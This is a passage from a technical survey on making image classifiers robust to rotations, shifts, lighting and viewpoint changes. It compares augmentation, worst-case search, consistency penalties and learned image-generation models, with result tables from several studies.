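3. Compute L(q(x), y) + λ D(q(x), q(x′)), where D measures how far apart the two outputs are and λ sets how much that distance counts.
4. Run the backward pass and adjust the weights.

### Random augmentation against worst-of-10

Engstrom and colleagues trained networks with random augmentation and with worst-of-10, using the same limits on rotations and shifts as in their tests. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

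| Dataset and training | Natural | One random setting | Grid of 775 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.0 | 63.4 | 31.4 |
| ImageNet, random augmentation | 66.0 | 68.6 | 32.9 |
| ImageNet, worst-of-10 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 52.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6 | 60.9 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, random augmentation | 90.0 | 90.9 | 58.9 |
| CIFAR-10, worst-of-10 | 91.3 | 92.4 | 69.2 |
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3 | 94.2 | 26.0 |
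| MNIST, random augmentation | 99.5 | 99.4 | 95.8 |
| MNIST, worst-of-10 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 97.3 |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, random augmentation accounted for most of the improvement, and worst-of-10 training added a further 1.5 percentage points on MNIST and 10.3 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, random augmentation raised grid accuracy by only 1.5 points, while worst-of-10 training raised it by 21.3.

The ImageNet comparison may not isolate the effect of random augmentation. Ordinary training on ImageNet already includes random cropping, which moves the object around the frame, and a network trained without it had a grid accuracy of 16.5%. Under shifts alone, grid accuracy was 60.4% with ordinary training, 45.2% without cropping and 45.7% with random augmentation. The last two figures are so close that random augmentation may have replaced cropping instead of adding to it, though Engstrom and colleagues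 don't say so.

On ImageNet, the random and worst-of-10 networks also differ by ten points in natural accuracy, although both trained on the same range of rotations and shifts. The difference on CIFAR-10 is only 1.3 points. Some other difference in training could therefore explain part of the large gain on ImageNet, and the gain of about ten points on CIFAR-10 is probably a better guide to how much the search itself adds.

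The range of transformations used in training also matters. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, notes that training on rotations of up to 10 degrees might not make a network robust to larger ones. Engstrom and colleagues trained on rotations of up to 40 degrees and slightly larger shifts, but tested within the original limits. With worst-of-10 training, the wider range raised grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 69.2% to 71.2% but lowered it on ImageNet from 52.8% to 50.2%.

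### Why average-case training leaves the worst case exposed

Random augmentation lowers the average loss over all settings, and a rare failure hardly affects an average. Suppose that a network misclassifies an image at 1% of the settings, with a loss of 4.6, and has a loss of 0.1 at all the others. The average loss is

0.01 × 4.6 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.145

Reducing the loss at the harmful settings to 0.1 would lower this average by 0.045. Halving the loss at the other 99% of settings, which the network already classifies correctly, would lower it by about 0.05. Extra confidence on easy settings can therefore lower the average slightly more than removing every error. The worst-case loss, by contrast, stays at 4.6 until the last harmful setting is fixed.

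The harmful settings also come up rarely. In 100 passes through the training set, random augmentation would draw one for this image about once. Worst-of-10 would draw at least one in about ten of those passes, and each time it would train on the resulting copy because that copy has the highest loss.

The CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation. After random augmentation, the network's random accuracy was 90.9%, slightly above its natural accuracy, so the training had worked as intended. But accuracy fell to 79.9% under the worst of ten random settings and to 58.9% under the worst setting on the grid. The network therefore classified about 21% of the test images correctly under all ten random settings but misclassified them somewhere on the grid, which suggests that harmful settings had become rare for these images but had not disappeared.

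### What the search costs

Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass per image. Worst-of-10 needs ten forward passes and one backward pass, so it takes 11/2 = 5.5 times as long if all passes take the same time. Engstrom and colleagues report a factor of roughly six. Repeating the forward pass for the chosen copy would bring the total to 12 passes and the factor to exactly six, but they don't say whether their program did this. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, a common rule of thumb, the factor without the repeated pass falls to (10 + 2)/(1 + 2) = 4.

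Searching the full grid at every training step would take 775 forward passes and one backward pass, compared with one of each in ordinary training. That is 388 times as many passes, so a training run that normally takes one day would take more than a year.

The number of possible settings grows exponentially with the number of perturbation parameters, because n values for each of d parameters make n^d settings. With ten values each, the three parameters of rotation and shift give 1,000 settings, and the six parameters of an object's pose give a million. The 147 lighting coefficients in Liu, Tao and colleagues' renderer (49 patterns in three colours) would give 10^147. Worst-of-10 needs the same number of network passes in every case, but ten random draws become a less reliable guide to the worst case as the space grows.

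Engstrom and colleagues expect that a more reliable search during training would improve the results further. Later evidence is mixed and comes from experiments that combine the search with a consistency penalty.

### Penalising inconsistent outputs

Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, trained networks to minimise

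L(q(x), y) + λ max over φ in Φ of D(q(x), q(t(x; φ)))

The added term is a regulariser, meaning a penalty that steers training towards a preferred kind of solution, in this case one that gives the same output for every version of an image. Their most successful choice of D was usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two lists of probabilities differ:

D = Σ q_i(x′) ln[ q_i(x′) / q_i(x) ]

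Here i runs over the labels. For example, suppose a network gives a picture of an upright dog probabilities of 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for "cat", and gives the tilted picture 0.6 and 0.4. Then D = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. The network labels both pictures "dog", so the tilt doesn't change its accuracy, but the penalty still pushes the two outputs closer together.

Worst-case training is a special case of the same formula. If D is the increase in loss from x to x′ and λ is 1, the two terms for the original image cancel, leaving only the worst-case loss.

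Yang and colleagues tested the penalty on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. They used the same limits and grid as Engstrom and colleagues. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five training runs.

| Training | CIFAR-10 natural | CIFAR-10 grid | SVHN natural | SVHN grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1 | 9.5 | 95.5 | 18.9 |
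| Random augmentation | 89.9 | 58.3 | 94.0 | 82.6 |
| Random copy with penalty | 89.3 | 73.5 | 96.2 | 90.7 |
| Worst-of-10 | 91.8 | 71.2 | 96.0 | 90.4 |
| Worst-of-10 with penalty | 90.4 | 77.5 | 96.1 | 92.7 |

Adding the penalty to worst-of-10 removed about a fifth of the remaining grid errors on CIFAR-10 and about a quarter on SVHN. Training on one random copy with the penalty did slightly better than worst-of-10 without it. This result may be more useful, because the method needs only about two forward and two backward passes per image, which is twice the computation of ordinary training, while worst-of-10 needs 5.5 times as much as ordinary training. The single copy probably does well because the penalty acts on any difference between the two outputs, so the network can learn even from a copy that it classifies correctly.

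These figures are probably a little too high, because Yang and colleagues chose λ by its grid accuracy on the test images, an advantage the networks without a penalty didn't have. But the penalty helped over a wide range of λ, so most of the gain is probably real. Differences of a point or so between penalties mean little. The grid was fine enough, since testing with 7,500 settings instead of 775 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 70.4% to 68.3% for a worst-of-10 network and from 75.9% to 74.6% for a similar network with a penalty.

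Increasing the number of random draws from ten to twenty hardly helped. With the penalty, grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 73.4% for one draw, 77.3% for ten and 77.5% for twenty, and Yang and colleagues report that going to twenty took about three times as long. Five steps of gradient search did better, at 78.9%. This is surprising because gradient search is a poor test of robustness to rotation. In their own results, one CIFAR-10 network scored 89.9% against gradient search but only 69.7% on the grid. Without a penalty, training with gradient search was also slightly worse than training with worst-of-10 (69.7% against 71.2%). Evidently a search that tests robustness poorly can still be useful for training, though nobody has fully explained why it works so well with a penalty.

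### When the most robust classifier is also the most accurate

Yang and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, robustness to rotations and shifts does not reduce natural accuracy. Rotations and shifts form a group, meaning that any two combine into another and each can be undone. Each picture therefore belongs to exactly one family, made up of all its rotated and shifted versions. Yang and colleagues use the term "transformation set" for a limited part of each family, such as the versions with a small tilt.

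They prove three things:

- Any classifier that minimises the worst-case loss is invariant on each transformation set.
- If every picture in a set has the same correct label, such a classifier also minimises the natural loss.
- If every version in each set also occurs in the natural data, then any classifier that minimises the natural loss must be invariant (given a technical condition on the loss).

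The invariance result holds because a classifier can't lower its worst-case loss by varying its output within a set. If it gives several different outputs, the worst-case loss counts only the most harmful one. Replacing them all with the single output that does best on average can't raise that loss.

The proof assumes unlimited data, training that finds the true minimum, and a network flexible enough to represent every invariant function. It also assumes that pixels capture a picture completely, so that rotating it loses no information. Real programs crop the corners and blur fine detail when they rotate an image.

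The weakest assumption is that the sets don't overlap. In practice, the search turns each training image up to 30 degrees either way from its starting angle, so the ranges do overlap. If a classifier were exactly invariant to 30-degree turns of every possible image, it would have to give a 6 and a 9 the same label, because six such turns take one to the other. Yang and colleagues deal with this by treating the search range as a larger set that covers the true one, so the loss they minimise is an upper bound on the loss in the theorem. The theorem doesn't apply to pixel budgets because their sets overlap too, and a chain of small pixel changes can turn a 3 into a 5.

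The experiments partly agree with the theorem. On SVHN, where house numbers naturally appear at various angles, worst-of-10 training with a penalty raised natural accuracy from 95.5% to 96.1%. On CIFAR-10, the same method lowered accuracy from 92.1% to 90.4%. The theorem assumes unlimited data, so this drop doesn't contradict it, but the drop does show that the theorem's guarantee doesn't extend to datasets of ordinary size.

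### Comparison with purpose-built networks

A network can also have some invariance built into its design. Yang and colleagues compared their training method with three such designs. G-ResNet applies each filter in four orientations, 90 degrees apart, and in mirror image. A spatial transformer network estimates how the picture should be moved and moves it before classifying it. An equivariant transformer network is a later variation on that idea.

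With ordinary training, these designs gave little protection. G-ResNet had a grid accuracy of 16.9% on CIFAR-10, and the three designs scored between 13.2% and 36.7% on SVHN. Random rotations during training raised G-ResNet to 71.6% on CIFAR-10 and the three designs to between 79.3% and 84.9% on SVHN. An ordinary network trained on one random copy with a penalty reached 73.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.7% on SVHN.

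This is good evidence that the penalty can replace a special design, but weaker evidence that the design doesn't help. G-ResNet's filters are built for quarter turns, but the test rotated images by at most 30 degrees. With random augmentation alone, G-ResNet still scored 13 points higher than the ordinary network on CIFAR-10, although it was also deeper (44 layers against 32). Yang and colleagues left combining a special design with a penalty to future work.

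One system, a spatial transformer trained in two separate stages, scored higher on CIFAR-10, at 83% to 84%. But that score came from subtracting the network's estimate of the rotation from the true rotation and applying only the difference to the original picture, which a real system would not have. When the system had to turn the altered picture back itself, its score fell to between 43% and 45%.

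### Unseen pairs of category and viewpoint

A program can rotate every training picture, but a collection of photographs rarely shows every kind of object from every side. In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) asked whether a network can recognise one kind of object from a side that it has seen only on other kinds. For example, a network might have to recognise a car model from the side after training on that model only from the front and on another model only from the side.

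They arranged the images in a square grid, with a row for each category and a column for each viewpoint. One of their datasets has 15,000 realistic renderings of five car models in five ranges of viewpoint, which makes 25 pairs of model and viewpoint. Another consists of photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable. They held out one pair from each row and column for testing and trained networks on a growing number of the other pairs, keeping the total number of training images the same.

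Training on more pairs of category and viewpoint substantially improved the results on held-out pairs, even though each trained pair then had fewer images. The results on new images of the trained pairs got somewhat worse. A fixed budget for photographs is therefore better spread over many viewpoints if unfamiliar combinations matter. However, the score combines accuracy in naming the category and the viewpoint, and the two accuracies didn't always both rise.

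Madan and colleagues also found that two separate networks, one for category and one for viewpoint, did far better on unseen pairs than one network that shared its layers between the tasks. Doubling the width of the shared network didn't close the gap. They explain this through individual neurons, the units that make up each layer. A useful neuron for naming categories should respond to one category and ignore the viewpoint, and they measure this with two scores:

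S = (a − b) / (a + b)

I = 1 − (highest − lowest)

Here a is the neuron's average activity for its preferred category and b is its average for the others, on a scale from 0 to 1. Highest and lowest are its average activities for the preferred category at the viewpoints where it responds most and least. A neuron with a = 0.8, b = 0.2 and activity between 0.7 and 0.9 across viewpoints has S = 0.6 and I = 0.8. The overall score is the square root of their product, about 0.69. The score rose along with accuracy on unseen pairs and was higher in separate networks, but this correlation can't prove that such neurons cause the improvement.

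### Unseen orientations of particular objects

In *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021) mapped which new orientations a network can handle. They trained networks to tell 50 individual objects apart, such as 50 models of airplane, so guessing would score 2%. Between 10 and 40 of the objects appeared in training at every orientation, and the rest appeared only in a narrow range. They then tested the networks on the objects with the narrow range, using orientations missing from those objects' training images.

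The networks did well on some of these orientations and badly on others, in a regular pattern. Small turns in depth from a familiar orientation worked, and so did in-plane rotations of any size. In some cases, so did views with a similar outline, such as an airplane from behind when training had shown it only from the front. Cooper and colleagues predicted the pattern with a formula whose two main parts are

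A = 1 − φ/180

E = |c · e|

φ is the angle in degrees between the new orientation and a familiar one, e is the axis of that turn and c is the direction of the camera, both with length 1. A turn of 18 degrees gives A = 0.9. An in-plane rotation has its axis along the camera's line of sight, so E = 1, while a turn about an axis 60 degrees away from that line gives E = 0.5. The formula takes the best match among all familiar orientations, passes each part through an S-shaped curve and adds them up, along with similar terms for the outline. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.8 with the networks' actual accuracy in every experiment.

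Showing more objects at every orientation improved the results for the other objects, but mainly for in-plane rotations. This pattern appeared with both convolutional networks and a vision transformer, and also when the objects shown at every orientation were airplanes and the others were abstract shapes made of blocks.

This limit makes sense. A rule for in-plane rotation that works for one airplane works for the next, but a large rotation in depth reveals surfaces whose appearance can't be inferred from other airplanes. Recognising that something is an airplane is easier than identifying a particular one, because airplanes share a general shape. These results therefore probably understate how well a network would cope when it only has to name the category.

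### Rare classes

Many datasets have thousands of pictures of some classes and only a handful of others. A network that learned to ignore the lighting on common objects could in principle ignore it on rare ones too. *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* (Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) studied changes that affect all classes in the same way, such as lighting and background. It found that networks were much less invariant to these changes on the small classes, even with techniques that balance the data between classes.

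The case for applying a transformation directly is strong when it has a formula, because a program can rotate a picture of a rare object as easily as one of a common object. Zhou and colleagues trained a generative model to produce changes that have no formula, which improved performance on several imbalanced datasets.

### Large models and fine-tuning on rotated images

Some of the evidence on augmentation with very large training sets is indirect. Abbas and Deny's comparison of EfficientNet-L2 with SWAG suggests that rotating images in training can partly make up for a smaller training set, but the networks also differed in other ways. Lilova and colleagues suspect that DINOv3's lead in matching parts across views comes from its training, which amounts to a consistency penalty without labels.

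Developers can try to make an existing VLM more robust by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of new examples. Mithila (2026) tried this in a master's thesis, *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models*. Mithila first tested Gemma-3, a small open VLM from Google with 4 billion parameters, on nine images at six angles each, producing 54 descriptions. At 90 degrees, the model described a wrinkled old man as a proboscis monkey, and a herder with horses as a man lying on the ground with the reflection of a dog above him. Mithila marked four of the nine images as producing biased or invented descriptions. The sample is tiny and includes images that had already caused failures, so it shows that such errors happen but not how often.

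The fine-tuning used a different model, LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters. Mithila trained a small set of added weights on four photographs at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, which took about 35 minutes on one graphics card. In the thesis, Mithila gives the number of examples as 24, although four photographs at four angles make 16. Mithila reports that the model's descriptions became completely consistent across angles.

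That claim has little support. Mithila evaluated the model on rotated versions of the same four photographs used to train it, so it could have succeeded by memorising their descriptions. Its consistency is doubtful even on these photographs. According to the thesis, the fine-tuned model always described one portrait as a young man in an olive-green beanie, but an output printed for that portrait describes a bearded man in a yellow hat.

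Niu and colleagues' larger fine-tuning experiment in *RotBench* gave unstable results, which is more reason for caution. But their model had to recognise the angle of rotation, not the object, so fine-tuning could still work for classification. Testing that would require photographs the model hadn't trained on, and a check that it still describes upright pictures as well as before.

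## Training with image formation models

A formula can tilt every training picture, but it can't turn the object in the picture or move the lamp. Training on new viewpoints or new lighting therefore requires an image formation model, written here as G(x, δ). It takes a picture x and a few perturbation parameters δ and returns the changed picture. Putting G into the min-max problem gives

min over w of E [ max over δ in Δ of L( f(G(x, δ); w), y ) ]

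Random augmentation and worst-of-k training work as before, with G producing the altered copies. Unlike a rotation formula, which is exact, a learned G only approximates what a camera would record. G may be unable to produce some real changes, and the network then never trains on them. It may also damage the object so badly that the label no longer fits. Searching for the highest loss makes this second problem worse, because an image in which G has blurred a dog beyond recognition has a very high loss.

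### Learning a change from two unmatched collections

In *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020) train G on two collections of pictures, A and B, taken under different conditions. For example, A could contain dark photographs and B bright ones. The pictures don't need labels, and those in B don't have to show the same scenes as those in A.

Training adjusts G until its outputs, taken together, look like collection B:

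distribution of G(x, δ), for x from A and random δ ≈ distribution of B

δ is random because one dark photograph could correspond to many brighter ones. This criterion compares whole collections, so a model can satisfy it even when individual pictures are wrong. If A and B each contain as many 3s as 8s, a model that brightened every picture but turned 3s into 8s and 8s into 3s would satisfy it perfectly, and the classifier would learn the wrong labels.

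To make such swaps less likely, Robey and colleagues use MUNIT, an existing system. Its encoder splits a picture into content (such as which digit it shows) and everything else (such as the brightness). A decoder combines the content with a new value of δ to produce the changed picture. δ has two numbers for small pictures and eight for larger ones, each between −1 and 1. MUNIT also contains generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes pictures and a second is trained to tell them from real ones, so the first learns to make more realistic pictures.

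Once G is ready, Robey and colleagues freeze it and train the classifier in one of three ways:

- Worst-of-k tries k random values of δ.
- Gradient search takes k steps in δ towards a higher loss, which requires a differentiable G.
- Random copies draws k values of δ and trains on all k pictures.

Each version also trains on the original picture.

Their pseudocode for worst-of-k adds up the loss over a whole batch and keeps the set of draws with the highest total. This search is much weaker than picking the worst draw for each picture, because harsh draws for some pictures mostly cancel out mild draws for others. In a batch of 64 with independent draws, it raises the average loss by only about an eighth as much. The text describes a search for each picture, so it is unclear which version the experiments used.

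### Results for brightness and contrast

For the most relevant tests, Robey and colleagues sorted real photographs by brightness or contrast. The photographs came from SVHN, the set of house numbers, and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. They trained the classifier on labelled pictures from the low end and tested it on pictures from the high end. They trained G on unlabelled pictures from both ends. The table gives accuracy in per cent. ADDA is an established method for adapting a classifier to new conditions using unlabelled pictures.

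| Change | Ordinary | ADDA | Worst-of-k | Random copies | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, brighter | 30.5 | 60.1 | 70.9 | 69.5 | 52.2 |
| SVHN, more contrast | 55.9 | 54.6 | 74.3 | 74.1 | 55.2 |
| GTSRB, brighter | 40.3 | 27.6 | 50.4 | 48.3 | 64.8 |
| GTSRB, more contrast | 44.5 | 14.7 | 68.4 | 69.4 | 55.1 |

The gains over ordinary training are up to 40 percentage points, but the ordinary network was trained without any bright pictures. ADDA is a fairer comparison because it used the same unlabelled pictures, and worst-of-k beat it on all four tests. ADDA did so badly on traffic signs, though, that it may not have been well tuned for them. Training against pixel noise hardly helped, with scores between 34.7% and 57.9%.

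Training on worst-of-k copies and on random copies always gives scores within about two points of each other. The weak search in the pseudocode could explain the small difference, since its "worst" draws would be close to random ones. A more important reason may be that the test pictures are a fixed set of bright photographs, so the scores measure accuracy under typical bright conditions, not the worst case that worst-of-k trains for.

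More searching didn't reliably improve accuracy either. In a separate test on brighter SVHN pictures, accuracy with gradient search fell from 81.9% with one step to 75.6% with five, and was 76.3% with fifty. Accuracy with worst-of-k rose from 81.2% with one draw to 83.2% with twenty, then slipped to 82.5% with fifty. Robey and colleagues suggest that more gradient steps find more challenging conditions. More steps could also find more of G's mistakes, and the results don't show which explanation is right. These scores are comparable only with each other, because they are well above the 50% to 70% in the table for what looks like the same change.

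The quality of G affects the classifier's accuracy. Robey and colleagues saved eight versions of one model during its training, from 10 steps to 4,000, and trained a classifier with each. The earliest version produced random noise, and its classifier did about as well as an ordinary one. Accuracy on high-contrast pictures rose as G improved.

### Reusing and combining learned changes

A generator that has learned to darken images from one dataset can also darken images from another. Robey and colleagues used a generator that had learned darkening from GTSRB to train a classifier on CURE-TSR, a different dataset of street signs. Accuracy on dark signs rose from 47.6% to 73.0%. This is useful when day and night images are available from one country but only day images from another.

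They also trained models on ten ImageNet categories and used them to train classifiers for 50 other categories. The test pictures came from ImageNet-C, which applies artificial changes such as brightening and fog to ImageNet photographs. Accuracy on brightened pictures rose from 26.9% to 53.0%. AugMix, a method that mixes many standard alterations, scored 0.56%, which is below the roughly 2% expected from guessing among 50 categories. Its scores for snow and contrast were also below chance, which suggests that something went wrong in those runs, so the comparison with AugMix is best ignored.

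Two generators can also run one after the other:

G(x, δ) = G₁(G₂(x, δ), δ)

On ImageNet pictures with both brightness and contrast changed, this raised accuracy from 13.6% to 49.9%, although the classifier had never trained on real examples with both changes.

Generators can also help with stronger changes than those they learned. CURE-TSR grades conditions such as haze from 0 (none) to 5 (severe). A classifier trained with a generator that had learned only the change from level 0 to level 2 reached 70.1% accuracy at level 5, compared with 47.5% for one trained in the ordinary way on labelled pictures from levels 0 and 2.

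### Learning from pairs of photographs

Matched pictures remove the danger of swapped digits, because training can compare each output with the picture that G should have produced. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, use pairs (x, x̃) that show the same thing before and after a change. Their generator is a conditional variational autoencoder, which has three parts:

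- The encoder looks at both pictures and summarises the difference between them in a short list of numbers, z.
- The prior network looks at x alone and estimates which values of z are plausible for it.
- The decoder receives x and z and tries to reproduce x̃.

Training maximises

E[ log p(x̃ | z, x) ] − KL( q(z | x̃, x) ‖ p(z | x) )

The first term rewards the decoder for reproducing the changed picture. In the second term, q is the encoder's distribution over z, p is the prior network's, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This term keeps the encoder's values of z close to what the prior network expects, so that after training the encoder is no longer needed. To relight a new picture, the program takes

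z = μ(x) + σ(x) · u, with ‖u‖ ≤ ε

where μ(x) and σ(x) come from the prior network and u plays the part of δ. The allowed set is a ball again, as in pixel-norm training, but its points stand for whole changes such as "lamp on the left". Existing methods for pixel noise can therefore search it with little modification.

Wong and Kolter propose two tests for such a set. The first asks how close the best picture in the set comes to the real changed picture:

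min over ‖u‖ ≤ ε of d( G(x, u), x̃ )

The second measures how likely a random draw is to resemble the real changed picture. They prove that a conditional autoencoder passes both if it does well enough on its training objective. For lighting, the average error was 0.006 for the best picture in the set and 0.049 for a random one.

A set containing every possible picture would pass the first test with zero error, even though most of its pictures would be irrelevant. The second test partly guards against this, because a picture drawn at random from such a set would rarely be good. Neither test checks whether the pictures keep their labels.

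### Real photographs under 25 lights

For lighting, Wong and Kolter used photographs of about a thousand real scenes, each taken under 25 different lights. The task was to label the material shown in each part of a picture, not to name an object. The table gives percentage accuracy on real photographs under varied lights, and then under the worst lighting found by a search over what the generator could produce within a small or large radius ε.

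| Training pictures | Real photographs | Worst light, ε = 7.35 | Worst light, ε = 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed light | 37.2 | 26.3 | 14.9 |
| Real photographs, varied lights | 45.2 | 38.0 | 27.1 |
| Random lights from the generator | 41.5 | 35.5 | 24.7 |
| Worst lights from the generator | 41.7 | 39.4 | 35.4 |

Training on the generator's worst-case lighting gave the best robustness to that lighting. On real photographs, it scored 3.5 points lower than training directly on real photographs. Searching for the worst lighting instead of choosing it at random added only 0.2 points on real photographs.

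Training on the generator's pictures still raised accuracy on real photographs by more than four points over training with a single light, so the generator had learned something about how real lighting affects a photograph. Anyone who has photographs of their own scenes under many lights should probably train on them directly. A generator makes more sense for a collection with only one photograph of each scene, if the generator can apply what it learned from other scenes.

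Wong and Kolter trained the generator on CIFAR-10 pictures with 12 artificial changes, such as blur and fog. Classifiers trained on its random outputs scored 90.5% on these changes, compared with 87.7% for classifiers trained on the altered pictures. On three changes left out of the training of both the generator and the classifiers, the scores were 89.6% and 85.0%, and an ordinary network scored 68.1%. The generator's outputs may work better because they include intermediate changes, such as something between fog and blur, which give the classifier more variety. The artificial changes are easier to learn than changes in lighting, though, because a fixed program made them and their effect doesn't depend on the shape of the scene.

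Gowal and colleagues tried to do without both pairs and separate collections. They trained StyleGAN, an image generator, to separate the factors that vary in an image, and then trained classifiers on harmful mixtures of those factors. The method needs no information about which changes to expect, but Wong and Kolter point out that it isn't obvious what the resulting set of changes will contain. A factor that mostly controls colour may also alter the shape of a face, and nobody has specified in advance which of these changes the classifier should ignore. According to Robey and colleagues, this work showed robustness to colour changes on MNIST and on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces.

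### Adversarial training on viewpoints

None of these generators can reliably show sides of an object that are hidden in the original picture, so modeling changes of viewpoint requires several pictures of each object. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) presents a method called VIAT, which builds a neural radiance field (NeRF) of each training object, as ViewFool does, and trains the classifier on views likely to cause errors. Alcorn and colleagues had already trained a network on renderings of this kind, but according to Ruan and colleagues, this helped only with the objects used in training.

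VIAT uses 1,000 synthetic 3D objects in a collection called IM3D, with ten objects in each of 100 ImageNet categories. Nine objects per category are for training and one is for testing. For each object i, the method looks for a distribution p_i over harmful viewpoints v:

min over w of Σ_i max over p_i of { E[ L(f(R_i(v); w), y_i) ] + λ H(p_i) }

R_i is the renderer made from the object's NeRF, and the entropy H rewards a wide spread of views, as in ViewFool. The main change is in the form of p_i. Training on ViewFool's single region of harmful views could leave the others untouched, so VIAT uses a mixture of K bell-shaped distributions:

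p(u) = Σ ω_k N(u; μ_k, σ_k²), with v = a tanh(u) + b

Each component k has its own centre μ_k, width σ_k and share ω_k of the views. The function tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1, and a and b then scale and shift the result to keep the search within the allowed range. For example, yaw can range from −180 to 180 degrees, so a = 180 and b = 0, and u = 0.5 gives a yaw of about 83 degrees. Ruan and colleagues use K = 15. Components that aren't needed shrink or overlap, so the search doesn't have to find fifteen bad sides on an object that has only two.

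The search estimates the best direction for each step from 100 rendered views. At the start, it takes 50 steps for every training object, or 5,000 pictures per object and 4.5 million in all. The harmful views must be updated as the network learns, but even a ten-step search for all 900 objects would require 900,000 pictures per pass. In *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, the shorter version of the work, each later pass therefore updates only one randomly chosen object per category, which requires 100,000 pictures.

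Ruan and colleagues also found that the distributions became narrower late in training, so the network was learning a shrinking set of views. To counter this, they draw views from the object's own distribution half the time and from that of another object in the same category the other half. This works because similar objects tend to be hard to classify from similar angles. The paper's plots for four sofas show high losses at roughly the same angles.

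### How much the search adds

The comparison includes two simpler methods that train on rendered views without a search. One uses the views most common for each category in ImageNet, such as hot dogs from above, and the other uses random views. The table gives accuracy in per cent on harmful views found by VIAT's own search.

| Training | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.0 | 29.1 |
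| Common views | 19.3 | 46.5 |
| Random views | 33.5 | 67.3 |
| VIAT with ViewFool's search | 58.8 | 82.0 |
| VIAT with the mixture | 59.6 | 83.1 |

Random views alone improved the ViT-B/16 vision transformer by 38 points and the ResNet-50 convolutional network by about 25. The search added another 16 and 26 points respectively, for total improvements of 54 and 51 points. In-plane rotation showed the same pattern, with random augmentation producing much of the improvement and the search adding a substantial amount.

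Using a mixture instead of ViewFool's single centre added only about one point in this test. The gain was larger against views found by ViewFool, at 4.7 points for ResNet-50 and 3.3 for ViT-B/16. Oddly, the network trained with ViewFool's search did worse against ViewFool than against the mixture. Ruan and colleagues think the mixture's variety makes a network less dependent on one kind of search, and the smaller gap between the mixture-trained network's two scores supports this. Even so, much of VIAT's benefit comes from training on harmful views, whichever kind of distribution is used.

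### ImageNet-V+ and CLIP-like models

Ruan and colleagues used the search to build a benchmark called ImageNet-V+. It contains about 100,000 renderings of the IM3D objects from viewpoints that fooled a ViT-B/16. Of 40 networks trained in other ways, the best scored 29.37%. VIAT raised ViT-B/16's score from 11.80% to 75.49% and ResNet-50's from 15.74% to 31.28%.

These two gains may come partly from training on the same objects that appear in the test. ImageNet-V+ shows the same 1,000 objects that IM3D contains, and VIAT trains on 900 of them. Ruan and colleagues don't say that they removed those 900 from this test. The results in the earlier table are more reliable because that test used the held-out objects.

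The benchmark's difficulty is clearer from the results of VLMs that hadn't trained on the IM3D objects in this way. The table gives their accuracy in per cent without further training. The middle column gives accuracy on the same objects seen from a broad range of views that weren't chosen to cause errors.

| Model | ImageNet | IM3D | ImageNet-V+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 65.1 | 53.4 | 2.5 |
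| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 76.9 | 66.6 | 38.0 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 82.0 | 76.2 | 48.5 |
| BLIP-2, ViT-G/14 | 77.4 | 83.8 | 57.9 |

The viewpoints must be responsible for most of BLIP-2's 26-point loss between IM3D and ImageNet-V+. The artificial look of the renderings can't explain it, because BLIP-2 did better on the synthetic objects than on ImageNet's photographs. The viewpoints were chosen to fool a different network, so searching for viewpoints that fool BLIP-2 itself would probably lower its score further.

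*Omniview-Tuning* (2024) trains CLIP-like models further to depend less on viewpoint. It adjusts only a small set of weights (6.6 million of 151 million in the ViT-B/32 version). The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-V+ for three versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP trained on two billion captioned pictures.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 37.1 | 59.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 44.2 | 61.7 |
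| ViT-L/14 | 53.2 | 69.8 |

ViT-B/32 scores higher after tuning than ViT-L/14 does before tuning, so on this benchmark a modest amount of training aimed at viewpoint helped more than nearly tripling the number of weights. The gain is smaller for models that started with higher scores, falling from 22.4 points to 16.6, partly because they had fewer errors to fix. All the ImageNet-V+ images are renderings, so these results don't measure how much of the gain carries over to photographs.

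### The cost of generating pictures

The first difficulty is collecting the data. Two unmatched collections are easy to assemble if the conditions occur naturally, since a program can sort existing photographs by brightness. Matched pairs take more work. Capturing a thousand scenes under 25 lights requires 25,000 photographs, and nothing in a scene may move between shots. Viewpoint training requires many pictures of each object with known camera positions, and each object must then be reconstructed. VIAT avoids photography by starting from synthetic models, but someone has to make or find them.

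Generation then adds to every training step. If the program tries k candidates for each picture, the step costs

k (C_gen + C_forward) + C_backward

where C_gen is the cost of generating one picture and the other two terms are the costs of a forward and a backward pass through the classifier. As an invented example, let each pass cost 1 unit and let C_gen be 5. With k = 10, the step costs 10 × 6 + 1 = 61 units, compared with 2 for ordinary training and 11 for worst-of-10 with a transformation that costs almost nothing. At k = 1, it still costs 7.

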